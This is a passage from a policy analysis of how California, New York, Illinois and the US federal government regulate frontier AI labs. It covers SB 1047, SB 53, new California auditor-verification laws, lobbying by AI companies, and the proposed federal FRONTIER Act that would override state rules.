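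People who make this argument often point to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Newsom objected that the bill set strict standards by model size without adequately considering whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

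However, the politician who tried hardest to regulate the frontier labs, Scott Wiener, represented San Francisco, the state senate district with the most of them. The legislature passed his bill, SB 1047, over the labs' opposition. Newsom then commissioned a report from experts, who emphasised transparency, and Wiener based SB 53 on their findings, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes. SB 53 does not require audits or a means of shutting a model down.

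New York also softened its law. Its legislature first set penalties of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million. Some safety advocates complained that the changes considerably weakened the law, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). New York has much less frontier development to lose than California, so dependence on local labs cannot be the only reason states retreat. Labs can also lobby in any state capital. Illinois passed the strictest of the three laws, as the argument would predict, but it also acted last and could build on the other two.

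Warnings that AI companies might leave California have had mixed results. In August 2024, OpenAI told Wiener that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. He replied that moving would achieve nothing, because the bill also covered companies headquartered elsewhere. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving as a last resort if the restructuring failed. OpenAI said it had no plans to go. The following month, Sam Altman assured Bonta that the company would stay and expand, which helped win approval, according to a later Journal report relayed by Asianet Newsable. It is unclear whether Bonta would have asked for more if he had not worried about losing OpenAI.

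Leaving would also harm a lab that relies on hiring from its neighbours. Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021 but opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto two years later.

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, both with OpenAI's support. SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and sets rules on conflicts of interest. For example, an auditor may not assign someone to a matter they were responsible for at the lab within the past 12 months. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law.

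Neither law requires a lab to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, but an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability. Labs therefore have a clear reason to support this arrangement. The industry was divided, however, as the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules the same day.

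Nine days later, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. According to Mondaq, the order also raises the possibility of placing state-approved verifiers inside frontier labs and developing a government-verified "kill switch", similar to the shutdown requirement he vetoed in 2024. This is some evidence that California will not always defer to its labs, but it is weaker than it looks because Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised on 12 September to admit evaluators, and the order has not yet forced any lab to do anything.

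### Federal efforts to override state law

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state rules on frontier AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withholding some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, a privacy lawyer, objects that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

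A lawsuit can still put pressure on a state before any court rules. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued. The suits may not have caused the change, but California's legislators could face the same pressure.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it overrides only state laws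 weaker than the federal one.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but these are too few to overturn a presidential veto on their own. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argues that conflicting state laws cost companies money and hurt small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a weak objection to SB 53 because the law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. Some defenders of state power would still leave the risks SB 53 addresses to the federal government. The National Governors Association proposed on 22 November that the federal government oversee risks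 of national and international scope while states govern how people use AI (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

An override on the FRONTIER Act's original terms would mostly affect duties that apply regardless of where a lab is located. The bill's savings clauses preserve generally applicable law, which should include Bonta's supervision of charities. Whistleblower protection is not among the bill's three restricted areas, though a lab might argue that it counts as risk transparency. California could therefore lose much of its power over what labs publish but keep more of the power that comes from having them in the state.
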